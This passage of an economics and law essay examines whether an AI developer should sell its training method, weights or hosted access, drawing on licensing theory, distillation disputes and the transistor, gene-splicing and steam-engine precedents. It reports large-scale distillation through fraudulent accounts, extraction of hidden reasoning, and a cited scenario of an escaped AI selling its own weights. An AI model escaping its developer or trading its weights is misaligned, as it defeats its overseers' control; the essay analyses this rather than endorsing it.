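Contracts also lead to disputes over what the buyer has bought. Proskauer describes how Fastcase licensed legal data to the AI company Alexi, then ended the licence and sued for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets. Alexi said the agreement allowed it to generate research memos from the data with its AI models, and in December 2025 it asked the court to keep its access open during the case. Data stays identifiable, but if Larch ended a licence for its procedure and the former customer later used a modified version, Larch would have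 to show that the version was still its own.

### Who owns the weights?

Weights raise a different legal problem, because nobody writes them. Copyright protects the expression of a human author. A developer chooses the data, the design and the training settings, and then a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. It is hard to point to anything in those numbers that expresses what the developer had in mind. The developer could argue that a photographer also makes choices and leaves a machine to produce the result, but a photographer's choices are visible in the picture. The expense of training isn't enough to earn copyright either. In 1991 the US Supreme Court refused copyright to the listings in a telephone directory and held that hard work alone doesn't earn it. American appeals courts do not appear to have decided how these rules apply to weights.

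The answer matters for open-weight licences. If Larch owns a copyright in its weights, it can sue anyone who copies them outside the terms of the licence. If it doesn't, the licence is only a contract, which binds a company that accepted it but may not bind somebody who gets the file from a third party.

The terms of such licences vary widely. Meta's Llama 3 licence banned using the model to improve competing models. It also required companies to get separate permission if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, a condition that applied to Meta's largest rivals. With Llama 3.1, Meta replaced the ban with a requirement that models improved using Llama carry the Llama name. DeepSeek released R1 in 2025 under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions, and expressly allowed others to distil the model. Meta can check whether a competitor's product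 has "Llama" in its name much more easily than it can find out what the competitor used in training.

Larch could also sell weights privately and rely on secrecy. Copying is easier to prove with weights than with a method, because two developers will not arrive at the same billions of numbers by chance. A company that had a copy without buying one could hardly claim to have found the weights independently. Further training changes the numbers, but a lightly modified copy still resembles its source closely enough for a comparison to be strong evidence of copying.

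### What distillation can take

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a customer's main way around the limits of hosted access, but it only partly works. The customer may also have Larch's model grade the new model's work during training, and it can keep running the new model after Larch closes the account. But it does not get Larch's weights or training procedure, so it has to start again when Larch releases a better model.

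Distillation is common. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, recounts that Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and said AI companies generally do this to one another. The recent dispute is mainly over scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

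Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the earlier total for all three companies. It also reported that dangerous abilities can carry over to a distilled model even when the copied answers contain little about the relevant subject, but that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not. The same month, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in a warning about distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

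Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Sokhansanj suggested that distillation may have mattered less than people assumed, because DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in the February figures yet made some of China's strongest models. Anthropic later attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, which weakens that point. But the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model learned from them, and DeepSeek could have built a strong model mostly by its own efforts.

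If Larch caught a customer distilling its model, it would have trouble calling the result stolen property. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that copyright protects expression, not methods of operation. The customer has copied neither Larch's code nor its weights. Sokhansanj adds that an AI system can't be an author, so its answers are copyrighted only where a human contributed enough to them. A trade secret claim is also weak, because Larch can hardly call its answers secret when it gives the same kind to anyone with an account.

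Sokhansanj thought the legal position would change if distillers obtained something the company actually withholds, such as a model's full private reasoning, but saw no evidence in July that they had. In September, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had extracted some of Claude's hidden reasoning. If Anthropic can prove this, it has a better trade secret case than the one Sokhansanj dismissed.

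Contracts are the more obvious remedy. Most leading developers' terms forbid automated extraction and large-scale querying, and a customer that breaks them can lose its account and face a lawsuit. Winning damages from a company in another country is harder. American computer-fraud law may help in some cases, but breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate it since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. Sokhansanj thinks the better cases involve people who use false identities to return after a company has cut them off. The offence in those cases is gaining access that way, and Larch still does not own the answers they collected from its model.

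The Center for Data Innovation (2026) argues that existing law is probably too weak to stop state-backed distillation on an industrial scale. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill, approved by a House of Representatives committee in April 2026, that would publicly list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Sokhansanj accepts that governments should act against fraudulent access, but opposes giving AI companies any new property right in their models' answers. Sokhansanj argues that the companies trained those models on other people's writing, and that letting them forbid others to learn from the answers would concentrate control of AI.

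The US government has taken both sides of this argument. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told a court that training AI on copyrighted text is fair use (Klaassen, 2026, *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*). About a week later, the security agencies issued their warning about Chinese companies that train on American models' answers. The two positions are compatible if the objection is to the fake accounts and not to the training. But that objection again protects access to the model and gives its owner no property in what the model produces.

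### What Larch can sell most safely

Of the three things Larch could sell, hosted access is the best protected because it relies mostly on physical control of the computers and only a little on the law, although competitors can still copy much of the model's ability through distillation. Weights are the next best protected. Their copyright is doubtful, but a stolen copy is fairly easy to recognise and doesn't reveal the method. The method is the hardest to protect once Larch has sold it. A court might invalidate a patent, a competitor can infringe it without being detected, and a secret shared with five rivals can leak or be rediscovered by others.

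Larch has one way to sell the benefit of its method without teaching it to anyone. A rival could send Larch its data and model design, and Larch could train the model on its own computers and return the finished weights. Training would take perhaps half the usual compute, and the rival could keep the model for good. But the rival would have to trust a competitor with its data and plans, and come back to Larch for the next model.

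## When does the owner earn more by selling than by keeping?

A rival that has bought Larch's procedure can use it to win Larch's customers. Selling therefore earns Larch more only if the licence fee is larger than the profit it loses to a stronger competitor. Economists have used small mathematical models to work out when that happens. They had factories in mind, but most of the reasoning also applies to AI companies, and an example with two firms is enough to explain it.

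### Two firms and one improvement

Two firms make the same product at a cost of 60 per unit. The price is 100 minus their combined output, so every extra unit lowers the price for both. If each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given the other's output, each makes about 13 units, the price is about 73, and each firm earns about 178.

One of the firms then finds a method that cuts its unit cost to 50. If it keeps the method to itself, it expands to 20 units, its rival shrinks to 10, and the price falls to 70. The owner earns 20 on each of its 20 units, or 400, and the rival earns 10 on each of its 10 units, or 100.

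The owner could instead license the method for a fixed fee that doesn't depend on how much the rival produces. Both firms would then make about 17 units and earn about 278 before the fee. The rival would have earned 100 without the licence, so it will pay up to 178 for it. At that maximum fee, the owner would earn about 456 in total, 56 more than by keeping the method. But if the rival bargains the fee down below 122, the owner earns more by keeping the method.

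Now suppose the method cuts the unit cost to 10. A monopolist with that cost would charge 55, which is below the rival's cost of 60, so the owner has the market to itself, makes 45 units and earns 2,025. If it licensed the method, both firms would make 30 units, the price would fall to 40, and each would earn 900. Even if the rival handed over its whole profit as a fee, the owner would have only 1,800. Economists call an improvement a drastic innovation when rivals without it can't compete even if its owner charges the full monopoly price.

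Keeping becomes better well before that. Let *g* be the gap between 100 and the old unit cost, and let *s* be the saving on each unit. As long as the rival stays in the market, an owner that keeps the method earns ((*g* + 2*s*)/3)² and the rival earns ((*g* − *s*)/3)². If both have the method, each earns ((*g* + *s*)/3)². The owner can charge the rival the full profit the licence adds, so selling earns the owner more whenever sharing raises the two firms' combined profit. Sharing changes that total by (2*gs* − 3*s*²)/9, which is positive only if *s* is less than two thirds of *g*.

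Hsu and Wang give the same threshold for this kind of market in *On the Licensing of Innovations under Strategic Delegation*. Here *g* is 40, so the owner earns more by licensing a saving of up to about 27 for a fixed fee and by keeping anything larger. A method that cut the cost to 30 would still let the rival sell a few units, but the owner would earn about 1,111 by keeping it and 1,078 by selling it.

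Larch's procedure saves on training, which a company pays for once however many customers it has, whereas the method in the example saves on every unit. But a company can spend the saving on a better model, and if customers will pay 10 more for the product, the effect on these profits is the same as if each unit cost 10 less to make.

*On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) finds that when licences are sold for a fixed fee, equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations but not major ones. This is a problem for the selling scenario, because owners would sell the advances that matter least to the balance of power and keep the large ones. The paper also finds that when two firms race to make a discovery and at least one would refuse to license it, a firm that would refuse gets it. Larch's willingness to sell is therefore not enough, because a competitor that would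 keep the same discovery may have more to gain from it, and so more reason to spend heavily on finding it first.

### Charging by the unit

A royalty, a payment for each unit the rival produces, changes the result for any innovation that isn't drastic. If the owner of the method that cuts the cost to 50 charges a royalty of 10 a unit, the rival saves 10 on each unit and pays 10, so it keeps making 10 units. The price stays at 70 and the rival still earns 100. The owner keeps its profit of 400 and collects another 100 in royalties.

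| Unit cost with the method | What the owner does | Owner's income | Rival's profit after paying | Rival's share of output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Keeps it | 400 | 100 | One third | 70 |
| 50 | Licenses it for a fee of 178 | 456 | 100 | Half | 67 |
| 50 | Licenses it for a royalty of 10 a unit | 500 | 100 | One third | 70 |
| 10 | Keeps it | 2,025 | 0 | None | 55 |
| 10 | Licenses it for a fee of 900 | 1,800 | 0 | Half | 40 |

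*Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model* (Wang, 1998) explains that a royalty can be better for the owner than a fixed fee because it preserves the owner's cost advantage over the firm that buys the licence. In this example the royalty beats the fixed fee by *gs*/9 for any improvement that isn't drastic. A royalty doesn't help with the method that cuts the cost to 10, because any royalty low enough for the rival to produce something would leave the two firms with a combined profit below 2,025.

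A royalty can therefore spread a method through an industry without making the owner's rivals stronger. In the example, both firms now use the better method, but the price customers pay and the rival's profit and market share are the same as if the owner had kept it to itself. Larch charged each of its five rivals a fixed fee of $300 million a year, which left each of them $700 million better off. If Larch charged by the amount of compute they used instead, it could take nearly all of the $1 billion that each saved. The rivals would still learn the procedure, which might be worth something to them after the licence ended. With hosted access they wouldn't learn it, and the price per request would work much like a royalty.

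To collect a royalty on each unit, the owner has to be able to count the units the buyer produces. Hsu and Wang note that competing firms don't often license to one another, partly because an owner may find it costly or impossible to monitor a buyer's output. They also list the buyer's difficulty in judging an invention before paying for it, the risk that the buyer will license it to someone else, and the owner's reluctance to share information that bears on its other research. Many firms still collect royalties. In a 1984 survey that Hsu and Wang cite, firms used a royalty alone 39% of the time, a royalty with a fixed fee 46% of the time, and a fixed fee alone 13% of the time.

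Larch would struggle to count how often its rivals use a training procedure, because it can't see into their data centres. It might have to settle for a fixed fee, and then the two-thirds threshold applies. Larch can easily count uses of a model that runs on its own computers.

Licensing looks even less likely in Hsu and Wang's own result, which covers firms whose shareholders reward managers partly for revenue. These managers produce more and compete harder, so a cost advantage is worth more to the firm that has it, and a rival earns less from a licence. The threshold for a fixed fee falls from two thirds of the gap to two elevenths, or from about 27 to about 7 in the example. The owner would no longer license the method that cuts the cost to 50 unless it could charge a royalty. An AI company that gives up profit to gain users is probably closer to this case than to the textbook one.

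### Why an owner might sell a large advance

These results assume that the owner can produce as much as it likes at the same unit cost. *Licensing with capacity constraint* (Colombo, Filippini and Sen, 2020) showed that an owner that can't may sell even a drastic innovation. Suppose the owner of the method that cuts the cost to 10 can make only 20 units, fewer than the 45 a monopolist would make. If it keeps the method, its rival can still sell 10 units made at the old cost, the price is 70, and the owner earns 1,200. If it licenses the method for the highest fee the rival will accept, its income rises to 1,825, because the rival can make the units that the owner can't. Charging a royalty of 20 a unit plus a smaller fee would raise its income to 1,925.

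A milder limit can be enough to make selling more profitable. *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly with increasing marginal costs* (Fauli-Oller and Sandonís, 2022) assumes that each extra unit costs more than the last, so two firms can produce a given amount more cheaply than one. If costs rise steeply enough, the owner will license an improvement of any size for a fixed fee. The rise doesn't have to be very steep. Suppose each extra unit costs half a unit of money more than the last, and the method again takes 50 off the cost of every unit. By the paper's formulas, the owner earns about 1,552 by keeping the method and 1,649 by selling it, which reverses the order in the table.

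A shortage of compute is the best reason in the licensing models to expect developers to sell major advances, since a developer without enough compute has to turn customers away. This reason is weaker when the advance saves compute. A method that halves the compute needed to run a model doubles the number of customers its owner can serve, so the larger the advance, the less the owner needs anyone else's computers. The owner can also rent more computers to add capacity without giving a competitor the method.

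An inventor with no products of its own, such as a university laboratory, has no sales to lose. *Fees Versus Royalties and the Private Value of a Patent* (Kamien and Tauman, 1986) finds that such an inventor earns more from a fixed fee than from a royalty, and that customers are better off too. If a laboratory had found the method that cuts the cost to 50, it could charge each of the two firms a fixed fee of 178, for a total of 356. A royalty of 10 a unit would earn it only 267, and customers would pay the same price as before the invention.

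When research is separate from production, the laboratory sells its algorithm, as the scenario requires, but one producer can still end up with the whole market. Kamien and Tauman also found that the inventor licenses a drastic innovation to only one producer, and the example shows why. The laboratory can get at most 1,800 by licensing both firms. If it offers a single licence instead, the winner will earn 2,025 and the loser nothing, so each firm should be willing to bid up to 2,025.

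Competition among inventors gives more support to the scenario. In *Licensing the Market for Technology*, Arora and Fosfuri (1999) described the choice as a balance between the income from a licence (the revenue effect) and the profit the owner loses because the licence creates another competitor (the rent dissipation effect). An owner that has the market to itself bears all of that loss, whereas some of it falls on other firms if the market is shared.

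Suppose that only one firm is in the market, with a unit cost of 50, and that newcomers need a licence from it to enter. It earns 625. If it licensed a newcomer, the two would earn 278 each, so the owner would have at most 556, even with the fee, and should refuse. Now suppose that two firms have each developed their own method of producing at a unit cost of 50. Each earns 278. If one of them licenses a newcomer, the three firms earn 156 each, and the seller can have up to 312, including the fee. The other original firm loses 122 and receives no fee. It then does best to sell a licence too, after which four firms earn 100 each and each original firm has 200, including its fee. Both original firms would have earned more if neither had sold, but neither gains by holding back alone, because it would earn only 156 if the other kept selling.

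Arora and Fosfuri expected more licensing where products are similar, because a new competitor then takes sales from all firms rather than mainly from the one that licensed the technology. They found this pattern in the chemical industry, where licensing was extensive in petrochemicals and limited in pharmaceuticals. They also pointed out that owners of competing technologies have a reason to agree to license less.

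In AI, this gives Larch a good reason to sell an improvement when other developers have something nearly as good. If Larch refuses a newcomer, another developer may make the sale, leaving Larch with the extra competitor but no fee. Larch no longer has this reason to sell if it finds something nobody else can match, because it is then in the position of the firm that earned 625 alone. So competition among sellers encourages them to sell the advances that several of them have, which would have done the least to put any of them ahead.

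### What the owner needs besides the method

Two firms with the same method are seldom equally able to profit from it, as the worked example assumes they are. The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and brought it to the United States in 1973. The machine was much more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and support that EMI wasn't equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare already had sales and service operations for medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's main features once it was on sale. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead, and it soon left the scanner business.

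Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* uses the case to explain why inventors often earn less than the owners of complementary assets. Some of these assets are generic, such as a running-shoe factory, which needs little more than new moulds to make a new design. If one factory charges too much, the inventor can go to another. Specialised assets, such as the service network EMI lacked, take longer to build and are harder to rent on good terms.

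Teece therefore advised that an inventor can safely license if the law protects the invention well and many suppliers can provide the other assets. If the invention is easy to copy and depends on specialised assets, the inventor should try to own those assets, because otherwise whoever has them will take most of the profit. Teece thought strong protection was the exception. Petrochemicals were one of the industries that had it, partly because many processes depended on a catalyst. Buyers could analyse the catalyst without learning how to make it, so they had to keep buying it from the seller. A company that sells a model's weights without the training procedure has a similar hold on customers who want the next model.

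Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's framework to generative AI. They expected that intellectual property and secrecy would not keep innovative newcomers out for long, but that established companies could do so by controlling complementary assets. They listed six:

- computers for training;
- the capacity to run models for customers;
- procedures for safety and governance;
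- benchmarks and other measures of performance;
- large amounts of data that are not public;
- the data that a model's users generate, which help to improve it.

On Teece's reasoning, a developer that lacks these assets should want to sell a new method if it can protect it, while a developer that has them can do well by using the method itself. Size matters in the same way. Larch's procedure would save ten times as much for a company that spends ten times as much on training. A small laboratory that found it should sell it, since the large company could pay many times what the procedure is worth to the laboratory. If the large company found it first, no small customer could offer enough to persuade it to sell. Sales are therefore most likely to move methods from small developers to large ones. More developers would then have the method, but the benefit would be concentrated among the large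 ones.

An owner risks much less by selling to customers in other industries. A company that uses Larch's procedure to design drugs doesn't compete with Larch for customers, so Larch earns the fee without losing sales. *General technological capabilities, product market fragmentation, and markets for technology* (Gambardella and Giarratana, 2013) found evidence of this among 87 firms that owned American software security patents. The firms were more likely to license when their technology had general uses and their industry consisted of many separate markets. Bocconi University's *When Licensing is a Winning Choice* explains that such firms can license into other markets without increasing competition in their own.

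A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it, and AI has more uses than almost any other. So Larch might license its procedure to banks, drug companies and carmakers while keeping it from other AI developers, even if the advance were drastic. But in each of those industries Larch would be like Kamien and Tauman's laboratory, and might earn the most from one exclusive buyer. It would also have to make sure that the drug company didn't use the procedure to build a general model, which is difficult to check when the procedure is a training method. The argument also holds only for industries that Larch doesn't plan to enter, and Hanson's UberTool Corp would have treated nearly every customer as a future competitor.

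### When the method also speeds up research

In the licensing models, an improvement only makes a product cheaper. An AI method may also help its owner find the next method, so the owner could lose its lead in research, as well as some customers, by selling it.

That is not always a reason to keep it. In the earlier example of the method that cuts the cost to 50, a fixed-fee licence was worth 56 more to the owner than keeping the method. Suppose that one of the two firms will later find the drastic method, worth 2,025, and that selling today's method lowers the owner's chance of being first from 55% to 50%. The owner's lost chance is worth about 101, but the rival's chance rises by the same five points, so the rival should be willing to pay about 101 more for the licence. The fee can therefore compensate the owner for a lost research lead as well as lost sales, provided that the rival believes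 the forecast and can raise the money.

A sale can fail when sharing the method reduces the two firms' combined later profit. Suppose an owner that keeps today's method has some chance of reaching the drastic method alone and earning 2,025. If it sells today's method, both firms will reach the drastic one together and earn 900 each. Their combined profit is then 225 lower, so the rival can't pay enough to cover the owner's loss. Selling today's method is therefore worthwhile only if the owner's chance of reaching the drastic one alone is below about 25%. If the later advantage would last ten times as long as the present one, the limit falls to about 2.5%. A developer that took recursive self-improvement seriously would therefore need only a small chance of a lasting lead to turn down an otherwise profitable sale.

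A royalty may not protect the owner either. If the rival owes it only on the units it sells, it pays nothing for using the method in its own research. The owner could add a clause requiring buyers to hand back any improvements. Larch would then benefit from the work of five other research teams, if it could trust them to report what they found.

But selling also provides money for research. If Larch keeps its procedure, it has $1 billion a year more to spend than any single rival. Fees from selling to all five would raise that advantage to $1.8 billion, even though each rival keeps most of its own saving. A seller with many customers might therefore stay ahead by outspending each of them, at least until competition cut into its ordinary sales. The five rivals together would have $3.5 billion to spend, but that matters to Larch only if they share what they discover.

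An owner that expects a decisive strategic advantage can't judge a sale by money alone. A company or government that thought it could soon dominate all its rivals might see no point in accepting payment from them. The rivals might offer almost anything for the method, and they would have a strong reason to steal it if the owner refused.

### What would a rival pay for a model that cost $1 trillion?

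Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, estimated what a competitor would pay for the weights of a very advanced model. In their example, a company, Alpha, has spent $1 trillion training the model and has no competitors, and a second company, Beta, wants to enter the market. The seller is the AI itself, which has escaped from Alpha and offers a copy of its own weights, but the copy would be worth the same to Beta whoever sold it.

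They assumed that a monopoly on the model would be worth one to three times what it cost to train, that competition between Alpha and Beta would halve the available profits, and that Beta would get 10% to 50% of the market. They therefore concluded that the weights were worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta.

The lower figure is right, since half of $1 trillion is $500 billion and 10% of that is $50 billion. The upper figure is twice what it should be. A monopoly worth $3 trillion is worth $1.5 trillion once competition halves the profits, and Beta's half of the market is worth $750 billion. To reach $1.5 trillion, Xu and Shulman would have to leave out the effect of competition or give Beta the whole market. Their stated assumptions give a range of $50 billion to $750 billion, or $100 billion to $1.5 trillion if competition is left out at both ends.

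The correction also changes whether Beta should train its own model. At $1.5 trillion, Beta would do better to train one for $1 trillion, unless the price of computers had risen or it couldn't wait. At $750 billion or less, Beta would lose money by training its own model and could enter only by getting a copy of Alpha's.

The assumption that competition halves the profits is the weakest of the three. Ben Pace objected in a comment that two sellers can undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of production, which would leave much less than half. Xu replied that he was unsure and had looked for data but found none. In the worked example, where the firms choose quantities, adding a second seller reduced the combined profit only from 2,025 to 1,800, so each firm earned about 44% of what a monopolist would. At 44%, Beta's copy would be worth between about $440 billion and $1.3 trillion.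 In a price war between identical models, it would be worth almost nothing. Developers short of compute would have less reason to undercut one another, so the higher figures are more plausible when compute is scarce.

Alpha has reason to refuse a sale in Xu and Shulman's trillion-dollar example, even though a rival would pay a great deal. If competition halves the available profits, Alpha's remaining business and Beta's payment together can't exceed half of what Alpha had before. A sale would pay only if Beta's entry more than doubled the size of the market. Xu and Shulman mention some ways Beta might enlarge it, such as operating in a country where export controls keep Alpha out, or owning robots or chip factories that make the model more useful. Without something like that, Alpha should turn down even $750 billion.

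Somebody who has a copy of the weights but no share in Alpha's business would lose nothing if competition ruined the market after a sale, and could gain by accepting far less than $50 billion. Xu and Shulman compared their AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund knowing its trading strategies. The employee may have only $100 million, but the strategies might be worth closer to 10% of the fund than to 0.01%. Thieves therefore have the most reason to steal the most valuable models, which their owners have the least reason to sell.

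## What happened when earlier technologies were widely licensed?

In 1952 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, licensed the transistor to any company that would pay $25,000. Its research laboratory, Bell Labs, had invented the device in 1947, and a modern computer chip contains billions of them. This license is the most useful precedent for the selling scenario because economists have since measured what other inventors did with the transistor.

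### Bell sells the transistor

The US government had sued in 1949 to split up the Bell System, which consisted of AT&T and its subsidiaries. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) reports that Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices. Bell's engineers had another motive. Jack Morton, who led transistor development, expected Bell to learn from whatever other companies did with transistors. Larch might hope to learn from its five rivals in the same way, but Bell had much less to fear from its licensees, because hardly any of them could compete with it in telephones.

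Bell charged transistor licensees $25,000 as an advance on royalties, which it set at 5% of the price of each transistor and cut to 2% in 1953. It charged no royalties on transistors for hearing aids. Bell also taught licensees at a nine-day symposium in April 1952, which included a tour of its transistor factory. Engineers came to rely on the published proceedings, which they nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook", according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. Accounts of how many companies attended range from 20 to 40. EEJournal accepted the count in Bell's own history, which lists 26 American licensees and 14 foreign ones.

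Bell earned very little from the licences. Forty advances come to $1 million. History of Computer Communications puts American shipments of semiconductor devices at $40 million in 1955, so even if every device had carried the 2% royalty, Bell would have collected $800,000 that year. AT&T's operating revenue in 1955 was $5.3 billion. Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs, and giving the licences away would have made no difference to its research budget.

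Power in the new industry did spread. By the late 1950s, according to Time's *Transistor Transition*, large companies such as RCA and General Electric still dominated transistors for consumer goods, but smaller ones led in many high-quality semiconductors. The biggest of these was Texas Instruments, which had hired one of Bell's researchers and expected sales of $90 million that year. Sony was a struggling young company when it took a licence in 1953, and within four years it released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. By the mid-1980s, foreign competitors had taken so much of the market that many people thought American dominance of science-based industries might be ending (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999).

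The licences were not the only cause. The federal government bought 38% of American semiconductors in 1955, which gave new companies a customer that cared more about performance than price. To isolate the effect of licensing, Nagler and colleagues compared 72 of Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents. The comparison patents were from the same year and technical field, and had received as many citations before 1952. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations give a rough count of later inventions. From 1952 on, the comparison patents each received about 0.15 citations a year, and the transistor patents received about 0.2 (around 135%) more.

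The size of the effect depends on which patents count as transistor patents. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used a broader set of 204 patents and found a 52% rise. There is also no close match for an invention as important as the transistor, and Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that licensing may have made some inventions happen sooner without increasing the total number.

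They also found no further rise after 1956, when the royalty fell to zero, and concluded that access and training had mattered more than price. But a drop from 2% to zero is a weak test of price, and we can learn little from it about a seller like Larch, which wants $300 million a year. The finding about training is more relevant to AI. Companies that had attended Bell's symposia increased their follow-on inventions the most relative to their usual patenting, although most of the extra citations came from companies that had not attended. A buyer of Larch's procedure might similarly need Larch's engineers to explain what the documents leave out.

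### The 1956 settlement

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a settlement that covered far more than the transistor. Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, free of charge. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents, but it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. In return, it kept its equipment manufacturer, Western Electric, which the government had wanted to split off.

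Watzinger and colleagues used the same method as the transistor study, on a much larger scale. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other companies and counted how often companies other than the owner cited them. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend from 1949 to 1954. From 1955, when the terms had begun to leak out, until 1960, Bell's patents received 17% more citations than they otherwise would have. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and larger or older companies by only about 6%.

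Four companies that gained nothing new from the settlement did not cite Bell more often after it. Three of them, General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, already had agreements with Bell, and the fourth had pooled its patents with Bell. If Bell's fields had simply been becoming more promising, these four should have cited Bell more often too.

In telecommunications, however, other companies did not produce more inventions, although about 42% of the freed patents belonged to that industry. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could use Bell's patents for free to build a telephone and still have no buyers. The final version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), reached the same conclusion.

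Competition came to the telephone equipment industry only after 1984, when a second lawsuit separated the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) report that the local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 but only 58% in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. Patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19% compared with similar fields, even though Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter.

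This is a serious problem for the claim that selling algorithms spreads power. Free patents helped newcomers only where Bell did not control something else they needed. If Larch licensed its procedure to a rival that rented its computers from Larch, the rival would still depend on Larch, as the telephone makers depended on Bell, even if a government had forced the sale.

The settlement's effect on research is more encouraging. Bell lost the income from thousands of patents but kept inventing, and the staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. But Bell was a regulated monopoly whose prices allowed it a set return on its investment. An AI company that had to give away its algorithms would have no such guarantee.

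### Cheap licences for gene splicing

Stanford University and the University of California had no products of their own to protect from competition when they licensed gene splicing. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a way to put a gene from one organism into another, so that bacteria, for example, could make a human protein. Stanford applied for a patent in 1974 and started selling licences in 1981 on behalf of both universities.

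The licences were non-exclusive and cheap. Great Patent's *Cohen and Boyer Patented the Tools That Built Biotech* puts the initial fee at around $10,000 a company, plus a royalty of less than 10% on products. Stanford offered better terms to companies that signed by 15 December 1981, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2011). 468 companies took licences, and STVP's *The Big Ones* (2024), a talk at Stanford, puts the total income at $255 million by the time the patents had expired in 1997. Initial fees made up less than $5 million of that, so the low starting price cost the universities little. They made nearly all their money later, from companies whose products succeeded.

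Stanford planned to spend most of its share on research, particularly in genetics and medicine. The selling scenario depends on sellers using their income this way, but the income here was modest. It averaged about $15 million a year, shared by two universities, while the federal government was spending billions on medical research.

Kamien and Tauman's theory suggests that an inventor with no products should sell a drastic innovation to a single producer. The universities instead licensed gene splicing to many companies and did well. One likely reason is that the technique had too many uses for any one company to exploit. The low price also gave companies little reason to challenge the patents in court.

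Critics of the gene-splicing patents have a good case that they did not help the method to spread. IPWatchdog's *Universities* (2018) quotes some who argued that companies would have adopted gene splicing anyway, and that licences only made products more expensive to develop. IPWatchdog disagreed, noting that many people credit the patents with starting the American biotechnology industry. Stanford had argued that nobody would invest in an unpatented method, but a company with one of the 468 identical licences had no protection from the other 467 licensees. A company that needed a monopoly to justify its investment had to patent its own drug.

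Licensees included new companies such as Genentech and Amgen, which grew large, and old ones such as Merck and Eli Lilly. Genentech used gene splicing to make human insulin, but Lilly, already the main American seller of insulin, brought the product to market in 1982. Like EMI with its scanner, Genentech had the invention but lacked the sales force, though it did collect royalties.

### Watt's steam engine

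James Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, kept much tighter control of their invention. Watt's 1769 patent covered the separate condenser, which saved coal by cooling the steam outside the engine's main cylinder, and Parliament extended it to 1800. Customers typically paid the partners a third of the value of the coal they saved compared with an older engine, so a mine that saved £900 a year owed £300. The partners worked out the bill using a locked counter on the engine that recorded each stroke. A similar device in its rivals' data centres would help Larch work out what to charge them.

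By 1800, customers had installed about 500 of the partners' engines, and the payments eventually made both men rich. They were happy to license people to run an engine but much less accommodating to anyone who wanted to build a better one. Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010) notes that they did their best to block competing technology.

Boldrin and Levine, two economists who oppose patents, argue that this set back the industrial revolution by "a decade or two". They blame the patent for the small number of engines built before 1800 and for the late arrival of high-pressure steam, which made smaller engines possible. The Open Source Initiative's *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* cites figures on the "duty" of steam engines, which is how much water they could raise with a given amount of coal. Duty improved by 3.8% a year from 1772 to 1813 and by 8.5% a year from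 1814 to 1852. These figures seem to support Boldrin and Levine, but the slow period includes 13 years after the patent expired, so the comparison cannot isolate the patent's effect.

*Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (Selgin and Turner, 2011) has a better explanation for the delay in high-pressure steam, which is that most engineers thought such engines were too dangerous. English law also let Watt patent only a particular device, not a general idea, and an engine without a condenser did not use that device. Selgin and Turner suggest that the patent may even have hastened the high-pressure engine by giving Richard Trevithick a reason to find a way around it. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* adds, from archival records, that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license.

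"A decade or two" is therefore probably too high an estimate. But the patent did hold back people who wanted to improve the condensing engine itself, such as Jonathan Hornblower, whose two-cylinder design the partners treated as an infringement. After 1800 many engineers in Cornwall stopped patenting, and from 1811 a monthly bulletin published the performance of the county's engines so that everyone could compare them. Progress was fastest when engineers shared their improvements freely instead of selling them or keeping them to themselves.

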